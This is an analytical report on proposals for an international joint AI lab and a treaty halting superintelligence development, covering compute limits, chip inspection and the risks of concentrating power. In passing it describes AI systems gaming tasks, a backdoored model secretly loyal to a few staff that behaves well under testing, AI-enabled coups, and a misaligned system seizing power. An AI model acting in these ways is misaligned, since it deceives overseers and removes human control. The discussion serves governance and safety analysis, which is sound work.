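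Scher and colleagues also say that they do not fully defend their view that alignment is so difficult. They point to easier problems that developers have not solved. People can still get around models' restrictions with carefully worded prompts, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. The events of 2026 strengthen this evidence. It is a good reason to doubt that developers are ready for superintelligence, but much weaker evidence of whether they need five more years or fifty.

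Their draft agreement does not exempt any lab. Each state would promise not to build superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance towards it, and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deemed safe. Some of these exceptions could cover runs above the limit, but they apply to particular activities and give no institution a general right to exceed it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has almost the same exceptions and also does not include a joint lab.

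A large safety experiment, possibly run by several states together, could conceivably take place under one of these exceptions. But it would need approval as a safe activity, and the ban on advancing towards superintelligence would still apply. CIGI would give its lab much broader permission for third-tier systems.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI eventually want something like a joint lab. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include the creation of a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution, years of success in alignment research, a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. CIGI's lab would do safety research from the beginning, whereas Scher and colleagues would wait for most of the safety research to succeed before any such project began. Hausenloy and colleagues, in proposing MAGIC, also suggested a limit of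 10^24 FLOP, but theirs was the level above which only the joint lab could train models.

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, has since made a case much closer to MIRI's. He now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep people in control of advanced AI. In June 2026 he wrote in the online magazine Persuasion that the only solution was an international ban on developing superintelligence. He argued that "no country has an interest in any actor, including itself", building a technology that could overpower every government. He cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

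Miotti's article does not mention an exempt lab. He may still support MAGIC, which would also have stopped whenever it could not show that its next system was safe. But a country that accepted his argument would have no reason to want its own scientists, or an international team that included them, to build superintelligence now.

The same position has wider support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Under the second condition, a joint lab might have to wait for public support even after its scientists had solved the control problem.

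Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that states might choose such a ban out of self-interest. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute. In their model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model has no option to build slowly in a joint lab, so the result supports a pause over a race but does not compare a pause with CIGI's proposal.

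### Can people learn control without building the systems?

Critics of a halt object that people can only learn to control capable systems by working on them. Some faults might not exist in weaker models. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves quote Amodei as saying that a developer has to give a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. If the critics are right, a lab that refuses to train the next model might never get the evidence it needs to continue.

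Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, and they expect people to be unable to recover if they fail to solve them. That would make practice on capable systems both valuable and dangerous. Whether a joint lab should proceed depends on whether it can increase capability in steps small enough that people could recover from its mistakes.

Hausenloy and colleagues think the joint lab might have to hold back if it followed MAGIC's rule of adding capability slowly and stopping whenever it could not prove a system safe. Under this rule, the lab would have to show that a system is safe before continuing, even if nobody had found a problem. The lab should bear this burden of proof because nobody could reverse the mistake.

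The joint lab has good reason not to jump straight to studying the most powerful system. It can still learn plenty from existing models, since developers can't yet reliably stop them from breaking rules. The lab could test new control methods on these models, try to break the methods, and then check whether they still work on a slightly stronger system.

But a small increase in training may produce a large change in behaviour. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn that capabilities can develop in ways that are hard to predict. The rule also doesn't cover the case where the missing evidence can only come from the next model. The lab's scientists would then ask for an exception, and members would have to decide whether to keep waiting or allow a run that their own rule forbade.

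Hausenloy and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the starting point, but a lab founded in late 2026 would be trying to match far more dangerous models, such as GPT-6 Astra. It could start with a weaker model, but its early results would then be less useful for the systems that worry people most.

A more ambitious version of the objection is that AI could do the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous to use. Alignment researchers would also need the systems to be aligned already, or a way to get useful work from them if they weren't.

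This is a good reason not to rely on the plan. However, Scher and colleagues concede that it might work if AI companies planned it in detail and were much more cautious than the field is today. A joint lab is supposed to provide that caution, so their objection applies more to companies than to a well-run joint lab, although greater caution would not make an early system any better at research.

### What 20 careful runs add up to

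Even a lab that takes small steps faces a risk with each one. Suppose every dangerous training run has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through 20 runs without a catastrophe is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%. The table compares this with the earlier example, in which five companies each trained one system with a 2% risk.

| Who trains | Dangerous runs | Risk per run | Total risk |
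|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, once each | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Five companies, four times each | 20 | 2% | 33.2% |
| Joint lab | 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Joint lab | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| Joint lab | 20 | 1% | 18.2% |

Although the joint lab is twice as safe as a company, ten of its runs carry as much risk as one run by each of the five companies, and 20 carry almost twice as much. The companies would probably not have stopped at one run each either, and 20 runs by the joint lab are still less risky than 20 runs by the companies. But the gain from exclusivity depends on both how many dangerous runs the lab does and how carefully it does them.

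To keep the total risk over 20 runs to 1%, the lab would have to keep the risk of each run to about one in 2,000. If the runs share the same flaws, the total could be lower than the figure in the table, because most of the danger would show up in the first run.

The risk per run will probably rise if each system is more capable than the last. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time, reaching 2% on the twentieth run. The total risk over all twenty runs is then about 19%, and the last six contribute about half of it. If the lab stopped after 14 runs, it would reduce the total to about 10% and keep most of its research programme, giving up only the most powerful runs.

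A record of successful runs would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the true risk were 1% per run, the lab would have an 83% chance of completing 19 runs safely. If it were 5%, the chance would still be 38%. Nineteen successes would favour the lower estimate by only about two to one, yet they could make the twentieth run feel routine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this complacency to the way states came to treat nuclear deterrence as permanently reliable because no nuclear war had happened yet.

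### Who would restrain the lab?

Under the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the lab could train or run a system above the licensed limit only if the agency recommended it, the council authorised it, and the potential global benefits justified it.

Roussel and colleagues give safe success a value of 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, on the same scale. For a lab with no rivals, a run with a 15% risk of catastrophe then has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15C, so it is justified only if a catastrophe is less than about 5.7 times as bad as success is good. At a 1% risk, the threshold rises to 99 times. Human extinction could easily exceed either threshold. The calculation also favors going ahead, because it assumes that the alternative is never to build the system. If the lab could get the same benefits later at a lower risk, it should refuse more often, unless delay would do too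 much harm.

The council's member governments would have to weigh benefits they could easily imagine, such as new medicines, against a catastrophe that had never happened. Their citizens would want the medicines, and a government that had closed its own AI projects to join would also expect something in return.

The lab's staff would have their own reasons to push for another training run. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the world's best researchers by offering computing power and research that nobody else could. If the lab stopped training, its staff would lose the main attraction of the job, and MAGIC would bar them from similar work after they left. They would know more about the next system than anyone on the council, and many would sincerely believe it was safe.

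Past spending would add to the pressure to use the lab's data centre. The money is gone whether or not the lab runs the machines, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But ministers would have to explain to voters why some of the most expensive machines in the world were idle.

CIGI's institutions would protect against some of this, since the agency does not run a laboratory and so would have no need to keep one busy. But the lab, like the agency and the commission, would send recommendations directly to the council, so enthusiastic scientists would not have to persuade the agency first. The council could also allow a doubtful run by raising the risk thresholds or using the draft's exception for fourth-tier systems.

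CIGI's list of functions has the agency monitor states and firms, but it assigns no one to inspect the lab or to stop a run after the council has approved it. Hausenloy and colleagues want a way to abort a run that shows signs of danger, and Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause the runs it monitors. A joint lab would also need a way to stop runs midway, because the council would approve each one based only on what it knew before the run began.

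The voting rule also matters, and CIGI doesn't specify one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let ten members of a 15-member council approve an exception to the training limit. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, either the United States or China could veto an exception. A veto makes it harder to start a dangerous run, but it can also make it harder to impose a stricter limit. In an emergency, the agreement's director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

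A joint lab could require broad agreement to start a run and allow a few members to stop one. Those members could abuse this power, for instance by blocking a medical project until they got a concession on trade. The other members would have to decide how much obstruction to accept in return for being able to stop a run in time.

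## Where would the line be drawn, and could it be enforced?

To reserve dangerous training for the joint lab, its members need a limit on outside training runs that an inspector can check before a run starts, and a way to find people who exceed it in secret. Most proposals set the limit by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP.

### A limit that models passed years ago

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two compute thresholds for MAGIC's treaty. Developers whose training runs reached the lower threshold would face closer monitoring, stricter reporting and regular audits under their own country's rules. Only MAGIC could carry out training runs that reached the higher one. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP was meant to suit the models of 2023.

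Developers had already passed the limit of 10^24 FLOP when the proposal appeared. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, 20 times the limit, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, 500 times the limit. Some models trained with much less compute also exceed it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

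A treaty can still set a limit below current practice. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But a limit of 10^24 would stop companies from repeating training runs they have already done, which is a much bigger demand than only banning larger ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. Four set a compute limit above which training would be prohibited, ranging from 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft to 10^27 in two others. One of those two is a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, and its limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC paper Miotti co-wrote two years earlier. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, as they concede, nobody knows how large a training run has to be before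 the result is dangerous.

Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for extra government scrutiny, which is meant to rise so that it affects only a few companies. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's threshold to fall. Both make sense because the thresholds serve different purposes. A threshold for scrutinising the largest developers should rise as the largest models grow, but one that keeps everyone below a certain level of danger has to fall as reaching that level takes less compute, which is already happening.

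### How fast the line drifts

Scher and colleagues say the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, a figure from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and other researchers. If the computation falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^24 / r^t FLOP after t years. The table shows the results for threefold and sixfold yearly falls.

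| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The same arithmetic applies to MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with that much compute in late 2026 can match one that needed roughly 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP three years earlier, a little more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. MAGIC's first task was to match GPT-4 safely. If the treaty had come into force in 2023 and nobody had lowered the limit, any company could now legally match GPT-4 by ordinary methods.

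The true rate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval from Ho and his co-authors works out to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, so the sixfold column is slightly above that range. They measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how good a model is at hacking or biology.

Progress is also uneven. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals nearly two years of average progress. A regulator who cut the limit by two-thirds every year could therefore still fall two years behind because of a single invention.

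### Computation that a training limit misses

A limit on training works best if most of a model's ability comes from one large run, which is less true than it used to be. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts rather than adjusting the weights, so a treaty's drafters have to decide whether that computation counts towards the limit.

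Scher and colleagues' draft counts reinforcement learning as training. It also sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of any model that already exists when the agreement takes effect. This limit would prevent large changes to existing models but allow smaller ones. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fine-tuning (training a finished model a little more for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, which is less than 10^23 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which gives the small model comparable abilities for much less computation.

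A model can perform better without further training if its user lets it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. None of this computation appears in the training total. Two organisations with identical copies of a model can therefore have systems of quite different power if one runs its copy on more chips.

Limits on running models would be harder to enforce than limits on training them. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. They considered this a smaller problem in August 2025, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could contribute much to building superintelligence. With CIGI's joint lab, the problem would exist from the first day, because nobody else would be allowed to run a third-tier system either.

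### Drawing the line by capability

A limit based on a system's capabilities would address the concern more directly than a limit in FLOP, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The obvious compromise is to use FLOP to decide which training runs to examine, then test the model's capabilities at intervals during those runs.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies this compromise to a joint project. The project's monopoly would cover only training runs that exceed a high FLOP threshold and are aimed at either AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or AI that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Forethought singles out AI research because an AI that could do all of it might improve so quickly that people would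 have very little time between systems they can easily control and a superintelligence.

Companies could train everything else, including very large models for other purposes. Forethought wants governments to subsidise some of these models, such as those that forecast events, analyse policies or find agreements that benefit both sides, because they could help people cope with rapid change. A broad monopoly would hold back such models along with the dangerous ones. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to build their own AI industries if they could buy most of what they wanted.

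Forethought describes two ways to implement the rule. The first would require a company to get permission for any run above the threshold. The company would receive permission if it was trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve AI's ability to do AI research. The second would let companies train without permission but make it illegal to produce a system with the forbidden abilities, which is less restrictive but riskier. In either case, few companies could afford such large runs, so the joint project could audit each one repeatedly or place its own supervisors inside the company.

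The note describes two weaknesses in its own proposal. The list of forbidden capabilities might leave out a dangerous one, and someone might fine-tune a permitted model until it had a forbidden ability. Forethought thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more danger to get the helpful systems. A commenter on the note added that nobody has a clear definition of AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research.

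Forethought replies, in effect, that governments punish financial fraud without listing every form it can take. Fraud usually involves intent, so this is a fair answer for companies that cheat on purpose, but a company could also acquire a forbidden capability without trying. It might train a model to program better for ordinary customers and discover that the model is also good at machine-learning research, which consists largely of programming. A rule that considered only the company's aims would allow this model, but banning the capability regardless of intent would make the company guilty of something it couldn't have predicted.

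### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues' draft gives one of the most detailed accounts of how a limit might work in practice. It makes no exception for a joint lab, but a joint lab's monopoly would need nearly the same mechanisms, with one facility exempted.

The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit all the code and data in advance, along with an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an official list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

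An inspector cannot measure a secret run's FLOP from outside, so the draft also controls chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running efficiently take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with fewer chips could do a small run unobserved, but a forbidden one would take years.

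Each state would have 120 days to find all such groups of chips within its borders and move them into declared facilities. It would give the agreement's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had supervised their destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

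An appendix to the draft sets out a more gradual schedule, which mostly matches how quickly clusters of different sizes could finish a forbidden training run. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of 100 needs 117 days, so governments would register each just before it could reach that limit. The two-year stage is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the main text.

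Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility, and production would stop at any factory whose output they could not track. This is one of the more practical parts of the plan because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them.

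Inspectors would try to find out what the chips in the declared facilities were doing. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gave the same result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

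### Who could inspect whom, and what would happen to violators

The draft relies on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find undeclared facilities. States would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. If there were credible evidence of a secret site, the agreement's executive council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

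However, the council would initially consist of the United States and China and would order inspections only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each is also the country the other would most want to inspect. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. These sources are useful, but an intelligence agency that suspects a building from satellite pictures still needs someone to inspect the inside.

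States would first respond to a violator with measures such as trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. A state that did this would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

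Scher and colleagues want to spell out these threats because a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Such a threat would probably deter a small country with one secret data centre. It is much less convincing against the United States and China, which have the most chips, because both have nuclear weapons and either could veto a formal finding that it had broken the rules. Between those two, the agreement would depend mainly on each believing that it would detect the other's cheating in time to respond.

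### What inspectors could find today

Enforcement can fail if chips in a declared facility are used for forbidden work, if new chips go missing on the way there, or if someone hides existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the hardest of these problems and become harder to find as the limit falls.

How easily a data centre can be detected depends on its size. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records don't make such a container easy to identify, because millions of ordinary commercial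 customers each draw a similar load.

This table combines the cluster sizes with Scher and colleagues' figures for training speed, and extends those figures to the higher limits in other proposals. It shows how long a secret cluster would take to reach each limit if it ran efficiently without interruption.

| Limit in FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months |
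| 10^25 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10^26 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10^27 | 3 years | 32 years | 320 years |

A cluster just small enough to avoid detection by satellite could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, but would need about three years to exceed a limit of 10^27. Inspectors could therefore enforce the higher limit far more reliably. But this advantage would not last. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, matching a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, and the same hidden cluster could do it in about six weeks.

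These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively conceals a facility, outsiders cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of this range would be difficult to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^27 FLOP in four months.

No one has a complete list of existing chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest. Most of that million probably belong to ordinary small owners, but together they could fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

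Enforcement may be easier than the 10,000-chip detection threshold suggests. That figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to see much more. A large secret project also needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. If chip production is controlled, a secret stock cannot grow, and it would shrink over time because AI chips typically last only a few years. But better algorithms could more than make up for the lost chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, a hidden data centre that lost half its chips annually could still train a more capable model each year.

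Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about chips that inspectors can already see. They reason that, in the worst case, someone can cut the power to the whole facility. Ansari seems less optimistic, rating 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring and enforcement and finding that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. These include counters on the chip that record how much computation it does, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years to get them into widespread use.

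The two assessments are compatible. Turning everything off works now, but it would stop hospitals and businesses from using the AI that the agreement is supposed to let them keep. Blocking forbidden training while allowing permitted work would require people on site at many data centres for several years. Programs that recognise AI training from a chip's activity have reached 95% accuracy when the owner cooperates, but Ansari found no systematic test against an owner who was trying to fool them.

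Newer methods may reduce the need to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to attach a device to every chip. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner had used the computing power, from which they would still have to work out whether the owner had obeyed the rules.

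### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally keep the chips for a training run in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer algorithms greatly reduce how much data they need to exchange. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, and that one such project combined its results only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether these methods can match the largest centralised runs.

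If a model can be trained across separate sites, a developer could divide a forbidden run among many that each looked ordinary, and no cloud company would see all of it. The draft agreement would treat chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, and would forbid research on training methods that help developers avoid monitored facilities. These rules would make such a run illegal but no easier to find. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade, which would remove the main reason for regulating computing power.

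This threat seems more serious for a low limit than for a high one, because a secret run of 10^27 FLOP would still need thousands of chips in total and many people to manage them, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would not.

### Models that already exist and states that stay outside

Scher and colleagues' agreement would leave existing models in use. The monopoly of CIGI's joint lab would be harder to enforce, because it also covers running third-tier systems. A company that already had such a system when the treaty came into force would have to hand over the weights or delete them. Inspectors could check that the company had stopped running the model in its declared data centres, but they could not prove that it had destroyed every copy. The monopoly would therefore be more credible for systems that nobody has built yet.

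A state that refused to join would have no obligations to inspectors. Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. It could still rent computing power from members, but only under the same monitoring as everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, so these restrictions would severely handicap most countries. They would handicap China much less, because it has its own emerging chip industry.

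Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses based on the gaps between models in 2025, but they suggest that controlling chip exports matters at least as much as how many countries sign.

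### The cost to privacy and free research

Inspectors would see a great deal of private information. For every run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to let the technical body's staff examine all the training data, which might include medical or banking records. The draft would require logs of who looked at the data and forbid inspectors from taking any of it away. Ansari argues that better technology can reduce the conflict between privacy and verification but can't eliminate it, because inspectors can be less sure of their findings when they see less.

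A higher limit would affect far fewer people. Forethought's proposal would place supervisors in a handful of companies that could afford enormous training runs. Scher and colleagues' proposal would cover any university or start-up with more than about half a million dollars' worth of chips.

The restrictions on research are more unusual. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Officials could interview people who had worked in the field and track their jobs, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations that seemed especially risky. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only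 about 5,000 researchers. However, roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would still be allowed. The boundary would be hard to enforce, however, because a method invented for drug discovery might also improve general models. Some safety research could be restricted too, if a technique that made models easier to understand also made them cheaper to train.

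American law offers a precedent for secrecy in science. Since 1946, it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Secrecy would also be harder to enforce for AI research, because building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials as well as knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would make it very hard to detect.

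Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but defend these because if algorithms kept improving, governments would have to keep shrinking the largest group of chips that people could own without inspection. If algorithms improved threefold a year, an allowance of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. At a sixfold rate, it would take about a year and a half. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider "certainly not morally desirable".

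## What are the dangers of having a single lab?

If enforcement worked, nobody outside the joint lab would have a system as capable as the lab's. That would end the race, but it would also leave no one able to resist the lab, expose its mistakes or try a different approach. Critics therefore worry about who would control the lab, who would steal from it, and what would happen if its scientists were wrong.

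Much of the work on these dangers concerns a narrower proposal to merge the AGI projects of the United States and its allies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that a merger would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain they are. They also expect a Western project to make China speed up and try harder to steal the model, though China would have less reason to do either if it were a member of a worldwide lab. But a worldwide lab would have no rival to check it in the way a Chinese project would check a Western one.

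### How a few people could take control

In CIGI's scheme, the joint lab would both train and run third-tier systems. If those systems could do the work of scientists, engineers and soldiers, whoever gave them orders would be very powerful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single state that had signed the treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

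The government that hosts the lab has the most obvious opportunity to seize it. It controls the police and the electricity supply, and many of the staff would probably be its citizens. The split weights and shutdown switches in Forethought's plan for an international project would offer some protection. But chips have to decrypt a model to run it, so a host that took over a working data centre might obtain a usable copy. The host could also disconnect the switches before anybody used them.

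A few of the lab's own staff could instead train a model to be secretly loyal to them and behave normally until it had a chance to help them. Tests might not reveal this, because the model, like the coin-collecting agent, could behave well in every situation the testers tried. If the lab used that model to help train the next one, the loyalty might carry over. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would make such tampering easier to hide, because fewer independent experts could expose it.

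Leaders with lawful authority over the lab could also turn its systems on their opponents. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI did their jobs, the plotters would need far less human cooperation. The council might also use the lab's systems against states outside the agreement, or its members might help one another stay in office.

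Making AI easier to control could increase this danger, because a system that reliably follows orders will follow bad ones unless its developers have trained it to refuse them. The plotters might also lose the power they seized. According to a reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system might easily take power for itself.

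*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) describes three kinds of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. Advocates of a joint lab want it to reduce the risks of chaos and loss of control, but they have to show that it would not concentrate power too much.

Supporters' best reply is that several governments would run the lab and each would be wary of the others. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because members would insist on checks and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to rule without opposition, a national project under one of them would carry a 10% risk. The chance that at least five of the nine wanted this would be about 0.09%.

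Weighted voting can undo this protection. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could make most decisions alone, which returns the risk to 10% for those decisions. The founders' veto covers only major decisions, and plotters could use decisions that look minor, such as who runs security or which staff may alter a model. The leaders' intentions also may not be independent, since a dominant member can pressure its allies.

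### One lab to steal from

The joint lab would hold models that nobody else was allowed to have, so intelligence services would want to steal them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, including Irregular's chief executive. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop opportunistic criminals and the highest to stop the best-equipped states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first set of requirements for the highest level, at which a developer "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers, so even the strictest standard does not guarantee that the weights would be safe.

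An older assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers at security level two or three and estimated that reaching level five could take five years of research. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible for companies to keep weights from a determined state without government help.

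This is an argument for involving governments, but they could protect several companies just as well as one lab. A joint lab also has a problem that a national project doesn't, because the governments best able to protect it are the most likely to steal from it. If American agencies guarded the building, China would worry about what they could see, and if both countries' agencies guarded it, each would have people inside who could steal.

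Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But spies would try harder, and might start before the defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several small ones combined.

If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their best model to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A single lab could be four times as likely as each company to lose its model, and the overall chance of a theft would still be slightly lower, at 40%.

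If a thief copied the joint lab's model, though, only the thief and the lab would have a model that capable, whereas other companies could roughly match a model stolen from one company. Banks and hospitals would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with and would depend on the lab to protect them.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging projects would probably do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying to steal them. In a worldwide lab, the equivalent threat would be a powerful member that expected the agreement to fail and wanted its own copy of the models.

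Spies can also steal ideas, which are easier to carry than weights because a scientist can memorise a training method. RAND's research on protecting such algorithmic insights treats people as central to the problem. One of its core principles is compartmentalisation, under which each person learns only what the job requires. This limits what one spy can take, but also what an honest scientist can notice.

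Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. The technique is also a way to understand the original model's reasoning, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). In September 2026, American security agencies accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

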